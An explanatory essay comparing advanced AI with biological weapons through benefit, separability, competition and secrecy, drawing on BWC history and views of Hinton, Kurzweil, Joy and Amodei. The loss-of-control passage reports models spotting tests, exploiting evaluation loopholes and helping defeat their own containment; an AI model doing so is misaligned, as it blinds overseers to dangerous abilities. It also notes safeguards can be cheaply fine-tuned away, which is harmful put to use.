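# Is advanced AI comparable to biological weapons? Benefit, secrecy and competition in two dual-use technologies

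## Biological weapons, biology and AI: what is being compared

A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism or toxin, together with its means of delivery, held for hostile use. Anthrax, plague and smallpox are familiar agents. Barry de Vries recounts in the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026) that people poisoned wells and threw diseased corpses over city walls centuries ago, but the danger stayed small until biologists learned to cultivate bacteria and viruses in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Several major powers had weapons programmes by the Second World War, and Japan used biological weapons in occupied China. In their introduction to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) essay collection by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues, Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif cite a count of 23 countries that had or probably had a programme at some time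 since 1915. Most had dropped it by the time they joined the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that has banned these weapons since 1975.

Advanced AI means general-purpose systems at or beyond the frontier of 2026. The term includes systems not yet built, up to superintelligence, which is AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some people who fear such systems cite the BWC as proof that humanity can choose not to build a dangerous technology. Others answer that states lost very little by giving up biological weapons, whereas AI is useful to almost everyone and gives an advantage to whoever leads. Judging between these views first requires clarifying what is being compared, since a biological weapon is one application of a science and AI is a whole field of technology.

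### Dual use

The term that usually links the two subjects, "dual-use", has two meanings. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early-warning system for advanced AI, notes that US federal regulations apply it to items with both commercial and military applications, while other writers apply it to any technology that people can use for both good and harm. The broad definition covers technologies that serve either beneficial and harmful ends or civilian and military ones. The military uses of a technology are not always the harmful ones. An army that vaccinates its soldiers is using biology for a military purpose that harms nobody, while Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attempted large-scale biological attacks in the 1990s, was a civilian group.

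Biology is dual-use by any definition. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that techniques for designing medicines, proteins and industrial chemicals can also support harmful applications. Identifying how a disease does damage can help someone develop a therapy and, possibly, a weapon.

AI is also dual-use. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) explains that some tasks that require intelligence are benign and others are not, so AI is dual-use in the same way that human intelligence is. One of its examples is software that searches code for vulnerabilities, which can help engineers fix them or attackers exploit them.

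Biology and AI are both dual-use, but so is steel. The label does not indicate how bad the harmful uses are, or whether anyone could forbid them without losing the good ones. *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015), an article on the disarmament website The Trench, makes the more useful point that dual use becomes a problem only when someone tries to control a technology that others want for peaceful purposes.

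### The weapon and the science it comes from

Biology can be used to make both vaccines and weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans the weapons but allows the science. It also promotes the science, since Article X commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes.

So a person who says that AI is like bioweapons may be making either of two claims. The first is that AI resembles the weapon, something meant to cause harm or whose harm so outweighs its purpose that the world is better off without it. In that case, the BWC is a precedent for not building AI at all. The second is that AI resembles biology, a broad and mostly useful field that someone can use to make something terrible. The BWC is then a precedent for forbidding some part of AI while research and trade in the rest continue, which requires deciding what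 part to forbid. It might be systems built for sabotage. For people who think superintelligence would be uncontrollable, the obvious candidate is superintelligence itself, whatever its builders intended it for.

These claims are open to different objections. "AI is useful and germ weapons are not" is a serious reply to someone who compares AI to the weapon. It does not answer someone who compares AI to biology, since biology is enormously useful and governments still managed to outlaw one use of it. A reply to that comparison would have to show that nobody can distinguish the dangerous part of AI from the rest in the way the treaty distinguishes the weapon from the rest of biology.

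It is easy to confuse a comparison between AI and biological weapons with one between AI and biology. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, has a table comparing AI with nuclear weapons and with chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions, and it rates AI as the hardest case on every one. It rates the strategic value of chemical and biological weapons as limited and purely military, and that of AI as extreme, both military and economic. But this compares weapons with an entire technology. If the table covered biology instead of biological weapons, the value of medicine and farming would count too.

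In his essay for the NTI collection, as Paxton and Yassif summarise it, Tristan Volpe rates biotechnology itself as highly integrated, meaning that it runs through both the armed forces and the civilian economy, and considers its military uses hard to tell from its civilian ones. His assessment differs from that of *The Tragedy of Productivity* partly because the two rate different things under similar names. They also disagree in substance, since the paper holds that moderate effort is enough to distinguish civilian biology from a weapons programme.

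### What the treaties forbid

The problem of dual use arose in the first attempt to include biological weapons in an international agreement. In May 1925 a conference met in Geneva to regulate the arms trade. Theodore Burton, an American senator, proposed a ban on exporting poison gas, and the Polish delegate, General Sosnkowski, asked that whatever the conference decided about chemical warfare should also cover germ warfare. A technical committee consulted scientists, who said that all the materials for chemical warfare were in everyday industrial use. Professor Mayer of the Collège de France told the committee that making pharmaceuticals differed very little from making war poisons. An export ban would also have left countries without a chemical industry vulnerable to countries that had one. The committee therefore gave up on controlling the trade, and the delegates instead prohibited the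 use of the weapons, with germ warfare added by amendment. Nearly all the expert evidence that The Trench reproduces is about chemicals.

The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 bans poison gas in war and extends the ban to "bacteriological methods of warfare" (NTI, *1925 Geneva Protocol Text*). It came into force in 1928 and remains in force, with 146 parties as of April 2025 (Zanders 2026, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). States could still develop, make and store biological weapons without breaking the Protocol, and because states attached reservations to their signatures, in practice it forbade only using the weapons first.

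The BWC closed the gap. Talks progressed in the 1960s, helped by Britain's proposal to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones and by the United States' decision in 1969 to renounce its own. The treaty opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. Under Article I, the parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. Other articles require them to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes, not to help anyone else obtain them, and to enforce the ban on their own territory. The text does not expressly prohibit use because the negotiators were reluctant to duplicate the Geneva Protocol, but later review conferences have made clear that Article I covers use too.

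Article I bans any biological agent or toxin when the kind or amount a state holds has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion. It takes the place of a list of forbidden germs, and this report returns to it when comparing biological weapons with AI. A laboratory may lawfully keep a few vials of the bacterium that causes anthrax to test a vaccine, because vaccine work is a peaceful purpose and a few vials is a sensible amount for it. If the same laboratory grew the same strain by the tonne, more than any vaccine programme could need, its government would be in breach, although the bacterium had not changed. An army laboratory could also lawfully keep the vials, because the treaty separates peaceful from hostile purposes rather than civilians from soldiers, and protection against disease is a permitted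 purpose.

Article I similarly bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. As the Lieber Institute article explains, this broad wording lets the ban cover organisms nobody had imagined in 1972 without an amendment. The drawback is that it is seldom possible to tell from a flask what its owner intends to do with it. A list of forbidden germs would have been easier to check, but it would have been out of date within a few years.

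Almost every state has accepted these terms. *Biological Weapons Convention*, the treaty page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists 189 parties and four states that have signed but not ratified. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the same total for December 2025. In *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Filippa Lentzos counts 190 after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. The UN figure is safer to use, and the difference does not affect the comparison. The treaty has no inspectorate. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it on this point with the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes, which both send inspectors.

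### Deliberate use and escape

A biological catastrophe could begin when someone deliberately releases a pathogen or when one accidentally escapes from a laboratory. In the NTI collection, Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane argue that an engineered pathogen released either way is more likely than a natural outbreak to cause civilisation-scale damage. They also describe a mixed case, in which a state attacks one target and the disease spreads much further than the state intended.

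A laboratory that holds a pathogen for lawful reasons can still leak it by accident, and no article of the BWC covers how safely the laboratory must work. The treaty is meant to prevent deliberate use. It reduces accidents only indirectly, by reducing the number of weapons programmes that could have them.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI risks into a similar pair, malicious use and malfunctions. Some malicious use is already happening, with criminal groups and state-associated attackers using general-purpose AI in their cyber operations. (Whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon is a separate question from whether AI is itself comparable to one.) The gravest malfunction is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

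How seriously to take loss of control is disputed, and three assessments from 2026 neither treat the danger as established nor dismiss it. The Safety Report, published in February and based on evidence published before December 2025, judged that systems of that time lacked the capabilities for it but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also found capabilities insufficient, but reported growing evidence for the separate abilities a system would need to undermine human control. In October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rated the scenarios weakly plausible and took that as a reason to keep monitoring those component abilities. Much of the case for the danger rests on laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

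An AI system's escape resembles a laboratory leak only in part. A pathogen gets out when a seal or a procedure fails, whereas an AI system's own behaviour may help defeat its containment. The Safety Report says models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment and find loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected in testing. The Singapore Consensus adds two possibilities that are even less like a leak. People might deliberately release highly autonomous systems, or AI systems might accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence so gradually that there is never a moment of escape. This gradual accumulation of influence has no obvious counterpart in biology.

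This affects what the BWC can be a precedent for. Someone who fears that a government or a terrorist group will use AI as a weapon is worried about the kind of threat the BWC addresses. Someone who fears loss of control wants even people with peaceful purposes to refrain from building a system, on the ground that they could not contain it. The general-purpose criterion would allow those people's work. The closer parallels in biology are laboratory containment rules and, in the extreme case, a decision by scientists not to do an experiment.

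### Four questions

Restraint is a decision, made alone or by agreement with others, not to develop, test or release something when one could. States have shown a good deal of restraint over biological weapons. Whether we can learn anything about AI from that record depends on benefit, separability, competition and secrecy.

Benefit here means what an actor gives up by holding back. A fair comparison of benefits matches biological weapons with their counterpart in AI, or biology with AI as a whole.

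Separability is the extent to which people can give up the dangerous part of a technology and keep the rest. In biology, the general-purpose criterion was an attempt to write this separation into law. For AI, the questions are whether a comparable line exists and whether it would divide the systems themselves or only their uses.

Another factor is competitive pressure, the harm an actor expects to suffer if it holds back and its rivals do not. In 1925, Colonel Tevfik Bey of Turkey warned delegates that if some states prepared in peacetime to use gas, other states would have to take measures to import it.

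Secrecy concerns whether anyone would find out if a party cheated on an agreement. Parties need a way to check that the others comply, which arms controllers call verification, and they need it most when cheating would bring a large advantage and is easy to hide.

The answers are probably related. Professor Zanetti of Columbia, another expert the Geneva committee quoted, observed that a country could convert its chemical factories to war production almost overnight, and that this ease caused fear and distrust of any neighbour with a strong chemical industry. The factories were worth having and looked the same whatever their owner intended, so neighbours had to guess what that intention was.

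## The case that AI is different because it is useful

Spelled out, the argument that AI is too useful for the BWC to be a precedent goes something like this:

1. States give up weapons that offer them little, and biological weapons offered them little.
2. AI is good for a great many things, in civilian life and in war.
3. Whoever abstains from AI falls behind those who do not.
4. So the success of the ban on biological weapons tells us little about whether anyone will restrain AI.

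The conclusion removes biological weapons as a precedent for restraint in AI. It does not show that restraint is impossible, although people who use the argument often want to claim that too. They also tend to focus on AI's benefits and on rivalry, and to take the point about biological weapons for granted.

### Hinton and the atomic bomb

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made this argument in June 2025 when Steven Bartlett, host of the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, asked him how AI compares with nuclear bombs. Hinton said the atomic bomb was "really only good for one thing", and that anyone could see how dangerous it was (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He thought AI would be magnificent in healthcare and education and would help almost any industry that has data. He said we will not stop it because it is "too good for too many things",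 and because it is good for battle robots, which no country that sells weapons will want to give up. He added that the European rules on AI exempt military uses, and concluded that governments will regulate companies and people but not themselves.

Hinton repeated the contrast a month later in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), when interviewer Sir Richard Dearlove raised the idea of a global disarmament treaty. Hinton did not think it could work. He said that AI is mostly very good, while nuclear weapons are only good for blowing things up. The one attempt at a peaceful use he mentioned, fracking with atom bombs in Colorado, did not go well. He also thought AI was much harder to monitor, because an outsider would need access to a developer's servers and no developer would grant it. He saw no chance of anyone stopping AI, and thought the only hope was to work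 out how to make a superintelligent system benevolent.

In both interviews Hinton contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, and his point needs an extra premise before it can apply to biological weapons. The atomic bomb has only one use, yet several states have kept it for decades, so having only one use cannot explain why states give up a weapon. Their decision depends on how much that use is worth to them. Hinton's contrast can explain the BWC only with the added claim that biological weapons work poorly as weapons.

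Hinton came close to this point later in the conversation with Bartlett, who asked whether a government could pay a small group of scientists to make a virus. Hinton thought it could, but he expected such a government to worry about retaliation, about other governments doing the same to it, and about the virus spreading to its own country. Only the last of these worries is about a defect in the weapon, since a state can fear retaliation even for using a weapon that works.

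### Kurzweil's reply to Joy

The argument is much older than ChatGPT. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called on scientists to relinquish research into self-replicating technologies. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril*. He agreed that the dangers Joy described were real, and said he often defended Joy against people who thought them far-fetched, but he disagreed with Joy's remedy.

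He objected partly on humanitarian grounds, asking whether we should tell millions of people with cancer that we were cancelling all bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the same techniques. He also argued that in a competitive world, relinquishing technological advancement would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". He warned too that abandoning broad areas of technology would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

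Kurzweil's objections were to giving up technology in general, or whole fields such as nanotechnology. He accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, and even thought it a professional duty. One example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that engineers should not develop physical entities that can replicate themselves in a natural environment. Another was a ban on self-replicating machines that carry their own instructions for replication. Under a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, each machine would have to fetch those instructions from a secure central server, which would guard against unwanted copying. Kurzweil noted that this safeguard is impossible in living things, so nanotechnology could be safer than biotechnology in that respect.

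By this standard the BWC is itself fine-grained relinquishment, because it leaves medicine alone, so "economic suicide" is not a fair objection to every treaty on AI. Kurzweil's objection applies to giving up AI, and much less to giving up a narrow and dangerous part of it.

Kurzweil's support for fine-grained relinquishment is in tension with another of his views, though. He quotes Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had written that nobody can get rid of the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones, and he agrees that the benefits and risks are deeply entangled. If they were inseparable even in particular designs, fine-grained relinquishment would fail too. Presumably Kurzweil thinks they are hard to separate across a whole field but easier to separate in particular designs. His examples fit that reading, but they come from nanotechnology, and he offers no equivalent for machines more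 intelligent than people.

### The argument from rivalry in 2026

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, puts more weight on competition. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls the idea of stopping AI or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable". He argues that building powerful AI takes little more than the right combination of data and computation, and that if one company declines to build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he does not see how anyone could persuade them to stop, given AI's economic and military value and the lack of any real means of enforcement. He adds that AI stands to earn trillions of dollars a year, and that this much money makes even the simplest rules hard to enact. He describes this situation as a trap and AI as a "glittering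 prize".

Amodei treats the treaties against biological weapons as a precedent only for international cooperation to stop terrorists from making such weapons with AI's help. He is sceptical about most other cooperation on AI, but makes an exception here because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". His reasoning, like the premise about weapons of little value, is that governments can agree to give up what none of them wants.

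Donald Trump also appeals to rivalry with China, but without Amodei's regrets. In September 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all said frontier AI development needed to slow down. According to NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*, Trump called the fears about AI a hoax. He believes that whoever wins the AI race wins the world, that the United States is far ahead, and that slowing down would let China take over.

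### Will not and should not

Predicting that nobody will restrain AI is different from recommending that nobody should. Trump is making the recommendation. Kurzweil did both for nanotechnology, since he thought halting it was neither feasible nor desirable. Hinton mostly accepts the prediction but rejects much of the recommendation, which is easy to miss if he is quoted only on why AI will not stop.

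In a podcast of 6 October 2026, described in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), Hinton still held that AI will not stop, because its value to science, medicine and education is too great and the money behind it too powerful. He did not think people should refuse to use AI because of the risks. But Kommersant's *«Крестный отец» ИИ считает его способным уничтожить человечество* reports that he told The Times governments should ban the development of superintelligence, because scientists do not agree that anyone can build it safely and controllably. In November he told the Guardian that "it might be that we would have been better off never developing" AI. Tom's Guide's headline, *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, omits the "might".

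These statements are consistent if Hinton expects ordinary AI to continue, wants a regulator to vet it, and wants governments to forbid only superintelligence. They are harder to reconcile with his 2025 remark that the only hope is a benevolent superintelligence. That remark assumes somebody will build one, although a person can call for a ban and still plan for its failure.

The prediction and the recommendation also depend on benefits to different people. Expected gains for the people who decide whether to build AI are enough to predict that it will go ahead. Hinton told NDTV that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips, has a large financial interest in avoiding a slowdown. Recommending that AI go ahead requires showing that people in general will be better off. Hinton doubts this, even leaving extinction aside. Tom's Guide quotes him telling the Financial Times that AI will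 make a few people much richer and most people poorer, which he blames on capitalism and not AI. If he is right about both Huang's incentive and the effect on most people, AI could go ahead as predicted even though the case for recommending it fails.

Amodei's prediction that nobody can slow AI is a weaker argument against recommending restraint than it looks, because it partly reflects what people in his position have decided to do. He runs one of the leading companies in the industry whose behaviour he is forecasting. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On The Adolescence of Technology* complains that Amodei in effect affirms his commitment to racing and rules out doing very much, on the ground that others will go ahead regardless. Amodei's own essay calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, and the belief that nobody can slow AI may be self-fulfilling in the same way.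 His prediction may still be right, because one company cannot bind its rivals, let alone China. But his own position moved within eight months, when he joined the call for a slower pace.

### What the premises would need

The argument that AI is different because it is useful requires that states give up *only* weapons of little value, or at least that low value is the main reason the ban on germ weapons succeeded. It is plausible that states give up weapons of little value, but that is not enough to support the argument. If fear of retaliation or moral disgust were major reasons for the ban's success, we might still learn something about AI from the BWC, however poor the weapons were.

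Hinton describes another way states might come to restrain a weapon, even one he considers very useful. He told One Decision that nobody will stop autonomous weapons, because all the big arms suppliers are developing them. But he hoped that once armies had used them, states might react as they did to gas after the First World War, and each offer to refrain if the others would. Two years earlier, Fortune (2023) reported that he had proposed an agreement on weaponised AI modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Fortune pointed out that the convention had not prevented what investigators found were likely chlorine and sarin attacks in Syria in 2017 and 2018, so such a ban can be worth having even if it fails to protect some of the people it should.

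This route also requires a disaster that leaves people able to learn from it. *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton* (Booth, 2026) reports Hinton's warning that a large-scale AI incident, such as a temporary blackout of financial or power systems, could happen in 2026 or 2027. A blackout might turn opinion against the most dangerous systems, although it would be far less horrifying than poison gas. A loss of control over superintelligence might come too late for anyone to learn from it.

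AI is good for many things, but useful technologies can still be restrained. Medicines are useful too, and companies compete fiercely to sell them, yet governments keep each one off the market until its maker has produced evidence about its effects. Hinton wants a similar rule for AI, under which companies would have to give an independent authority good statistical evidence that a system does more good than harm before they release it. He cites thalidomide, the 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, to show why suing afterwards is not enough. So usefulness may be a reason to license a technology instead of banning it. But licensing usually applies when a company releases a product, and a developer could lose control of an AI system while still testing it. A country that approves AI systems slowly might also fear that a neighbour with faster approval will use them to dominate it, which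 is not a concern with medicines.

The remaining premise, that whoever abstains falls behind, is plausible for someone who abstains alone. But if every serious rival also abstains, nobody falls behind, so the premise holds only if rivals will not agree to abstain or nobody could tell whether they were keeping their word. Amodei and Hinton both try to support this claim, Amodei with his point about enforcement and Hinton with his point about servers. AI's usefulness makes cheating more tempting, but it does not determine whether a cheat would get away with it.

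Amodei's remedy seems to weaken the premise. He wants democracies to deny authoritarian countries chips and chipmaking equipment, which he thinks would set those countries back by a few years, and then to use some of that lead to build AI more carefully. If this would work, then powerful AI depends on a scarce input that somebody can withhold, which is hard to reconcile with his remark that it almost emerges spontaneously from data and computation. Withholding chips from a rival is different from reaching an agreement with one, but if chips are scarce enough to withhold, they may also be scarce enough to count, which would help anyone checking compliance with an agreement.

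### Benefit from which AI?

Most examples people give of AI's usefulness involve systems that already exist. Hinton told One Decision that his niece, who answers letters for a health service, had used a chatbot a couple of years earlier to cut the time each letter took from 25 minutes to five. In the October 2026 podcast, he described working with GPT on an idea for an algorithm that he had had 30 years earlier. GPT designed and ran the experiments in minutes, where he would once have needed about a week. A ban on building superintelligence would take away neither of these benefits. A state that forgoes the most dangerous systems gives up the difference between AI's value with them and its value without them, and we can infer very little about the size of that difference from the value of AI as a whole.

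The best reply is that the difference may be enormous. Amodei expects powerful AI to be like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of systems each more capable than a Nobel laureate, and to compress a century of scientific and economic progress into a decade. He also worries about these same systems, so if he is right, giving up the dangerous ones would mean giving up much of the benefit. But these gains are forecasts, whereas the niece's letters are a fact, and the forecasts depend on people keeping control of AI. When asked whether AI is good for the world overall, Hinton said, "If we can keep control of it, yes, otherwise no."

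A rough calculation shows how that condition affects the argument. Suppose the most dangerous systems bring a benefit *B* if people keep control and a loss *L* if they do not, and let *q* be the chance of losing control. Building them is worthwhile on average only if (1 − *q*)*B* is greater than *qL*. Hinton often gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe us out, though he insists that the number is only a gut feeling. If *q* is 10%, the benefit must be more than a ninth of the loss, and if *q* is 20%, more than a quarter. When the loss is everyone's life, even a very good century might not bring that much benefit.

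However, this calculation assumes that humanity decides together. A government that expects its rival to build the systems anyway will think that it bears most of the risk even if it abstains, and that abstaining only gives up its chance of being first. So it might join a project that it would prefer everyone to abandon.

How useful superintelligence seems also depends on what a government believes about the danger. A government convinced that nobody could control it would see nothing to gain, and building it would look rather like releasing a virus that spreads back to the country that made it. If a government thinks the danger is a hoax, it would see the same system as the most valuable thing a state could own.

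## The case that both share the same dual-use structure

Kurzweil's defence of technology in 2000 was a reply to Joy (2000). Joy's *Wired* essay, *Why the future doesn't need us*, called the American decision to abandon biological weapons "a shining example of relinquishment". Joy thought governments could and should do the same with the most dangerous parts of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. By robotics he meant above all intelligent machines. He thought computers would be powerful enough to support them by about 2030, and he was troubled that his own work might help to build "the technology that may replace our species".

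Joy thought the common danger in these fields was self-replication. Unlike a bomb, a microbe or machine that can copy itself may keep spreading after its maker has lost control of it. The worst weapons of the twentieth century had also required rare materials or large programmes, but he expected small groups to be able to do comparable harm with knowledge alone. He rejected defences such as an artificial immune system against rogue nanomachines, which might attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect. He concluded that relinquishment was the only realistic option.

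### Costly to invent and cheap to copy

According to Joy, the United States gave up biological weapons because they would take enormous effort to create but others could then easily copy them, and they might end up with rogue states or terrorists. A country that developed them would be doing its enemies' research for them, so it would be safer not to. The Nixon administration also thought germ weapons had little military use, so the danger of copying may not have been its main reason, but the argument is worth considering either way.

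This argument does not depend on trusting anyone. The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions, and on Joy's account it did so out of self-interest. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a leading country could sensibly stop before reaching any agreement with its rivals.

AI seems to have a similar cost structure. Training a frontier system is expensive, but a trained model is a set of files, and anyone who obtains them can copy them. Klyman and Piliero pointed out in *AI and the A-bomb* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2024) that many models just one generation behind the frontier were free to download, and that people could cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further. If a country pays for a breakthrough in AI, others may therefore get the benefit without paying to develop it themselves.

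However, abstaining protects a country only if nobody else would have invented the same thing. Suppose that copies in hostile hands would do the country harm *C*, and that a rival has a chance *p* of developing the technology whatever the country does. Abstaining then prevents only (1 − *p*)*C* of harm on average. For a weapon that just one superpower could afford to develop, *p* might be small. Amodei says that other companies would build powerful AI nearly as fast, which implies that *p* is close to 1, and in that case Joy's reasoning gives a leader almost no reason to stop. The true value of *p* may lie somewhere in between, because followers learn from the leader's work and would slow down if the leader stopped. But the leader would also give up whatever good the system could do, a loss that hardly applies to a germ bomb.

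Joy saw part of this difficulty himself. Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had come mostly from government laboratories, whereas companies were developing nearly all of the new technologies for profit. He conceded that these "do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses". He also thought that the harder it is to tell a forbidden activity from a legitimate one, the harder it is to check that people have stopped. He proposed a verification system like the one for biological weapons, but on a much larger scale and covering cyberspace as well as physical sites. He expected strong resistance to it because of the loss of privacy and trade secrets. He thought scientists and engineers would also need something like a Hippocratic oath, and the courage to blow the whistle even if they suffered greatly for it.

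The BWC was only a partial precedent for what Joy proposed. It had no inspectors. In 2000 governments were still negotiating a protocol that would have added a verification system, and the United States rejected it the following year. The treaty is also narrower than Joy's proposal, because it does not limit the "pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" as he wanted. It commits its parties to sharing biological knowledge for peaceful purposes.

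### One use forbidden and the science kept

A better argument from the BWC relies on this narrowness. Carnegie Endowment (2024), while urging governments to strengthen the treaty, warned them not to deprive humanity of biotechnology's "countless positive applications". No government would have given up biology in 1972, and none would now, but governments still agreed to forbid one use of it. They could do this because the benefits did not depend on that use. A company that makes vaccines, for example, loses nothing when its government promises not to make weapons. The usefulness of a whole field therefore does not prevent governments from forbidding something within it. AI is also useful, but if part of it is very dangerous and most of the benefits do not depend on that part, governments could forbid that part, as they did with biology.

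This is a good reply to Hinton's remark that AI is "too good for too many things", because he could have said the same about biology. But it only removes a reason for thinking restraint is impossible. It does not show that AI has a part that can be taken away, which the final step of the argument requires.

Negotiators defined biological weapons by their purpose, so they did not have to identify a part of the science as the weapon. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) recommends keeping that definition and working on how to apply it.

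The same rule applied to AI would forbid a system only if no peaceful purpose justified having it. This might cover software that a state built purely to sabotage another country's power grid, although an engineer could have a good reason to own something similar to test her own grid's defences. The rule would almost never cover a general-purpose system, since such a system always has peaceful uses. A company that wanted to cure cancer could lawfully build superintelligence under it. A ban on superintelligence would therefore have to be based on what a system can do, which would depart from the BWC's approach.

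### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, drew a line of this kind in its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Bloomberg Government reported the launch on October 22, 2025, in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. A system that scientists agreed was safe would therefore still be prohibited if the public did not want it.

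The signatories include Hinton, fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Many gave their reasons in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which its website now dates to March 2026.

Several of them make arguments that fit the comparison with biology. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and thinks controllable tools would deliver AI's benefits more safely and reliably. The actor Stephen Fry also sees no need for it. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, wants rapid work on tools that help to cure diseases, but not on "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". If they are right, superintelligence is to AI roughly what weapons are to biology, a part people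 can do without. Amodei would say that forgoing superintelligence means giving up far more than they think.

Other signatories seem to want superintelligence eventually. Bengio speaks of advancing towards it safely, which would require scientists to work out how to design systems that cannot harm people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He sees it as a demand for adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers think has a significant chance of causing human extinction. But another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes the statement as an unequivocal call for a global ban, and contrasts it with the 2023 call for a temporary pause.

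The wording allows both readings. A prohibition with conditions for lifting it could last three years or forever, depending on whether anyone solves the safety problem and whether the public then supports lifting it. The BWC has no such conditions. Its parties undertake never to make biological weapons, and no advance in safety would make a plague bomb acceptable, because its purpose is to cause harm. If scientists could make superintelligence safe, much of the case for prohibiting it would disappear. In this respect the statement has more in common with the pauses biologists have placed on some of their own experiments, or with Hinton's proposal that AI companies should have to produce evidence of safety before release.

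It is also not entirely clear what the statement would forbid. The statement defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", whereas the press release says "most cognitive tasks". A system could meet the press release's definition years before it met the statement's. Developers also cannot be sure what a system can do until they have trained it, so a ban on development would have to cover training that might produce superintelligence, and someone would have to judge when that was likely.

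In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the statement as ruling out only actions that have a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence. He thinks any reasonable implementation would have little effect on AI development for the next few years. But such a prohibition depends on superintelligence being more than a few years away, and on people recognising the last step before they take it. Joy had warned against relying on that recognition. The final step to the atomic bomb was large and hard, he wrote, but a breakthrough to self-replicating machines could come suddenly.

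The second condition depends on the public. In an American poll that the Future of Life Institute released alongside the statement, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. He presumably subtracted the 5% from 100%, which would count people who were undecided or wanted only light regulation as opponents of a race. The 64% is the better figure, though it comes from an organisation campaigning for the prohibition. The petition has also grown, to 71,390 signatures according to one copy of the statement's web page and more than 110,000 according to the campaign group PauseAI, though the parties to a treaty would be governments.

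### What counts as an AI weapon

Some people who look to the BWC for lessons about AI doubt that anyone could define an "AI weapon", so they consider a complete ban implausible. Others reply that some cases are clear, such as a system designed to find and destroy targets by itself. They think distinguishing such a system from related civilian technology would not be much harder than distinguishing biological weapons from civilian biology. They also suggest that governments could ban research devoted to creating artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, while still allowing image classification and text generation.

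The first of these examples is convincing because it defines the weapon by its purpose, as the BWC does. The AGI example is weaker in hindsight, because today's general-purpose systems grew out of programs that generate text. A ban on AGI research that exempted text generation would have exempted the main route towards AGI.

Supporters of a ban on AGI admit that society does not think of AGI as a weapon. They expect this could change, because many of AGI's proponents say it will be the most powerful technology ever invented and because the American military and intelligence agencies are interested in it. They are probably right that it could, and if it did, governments might be more willing to ban AGI. But governments would still have to specify which research projects the ban covered.

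Another approach is to list particular things that nobody may do, instead of relying on a general definition. *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA* takes this approach. It is the French version of a call for "red lines" that campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025, and it urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. The campaign does not endorse any specific line, but it gives examples. Some concern how people use AI, such as letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, or deploying weapons that kill without meaningful human control. These follow the BWC closely, because each would prohibit one use of the technology while leaving the technology itself lawful.

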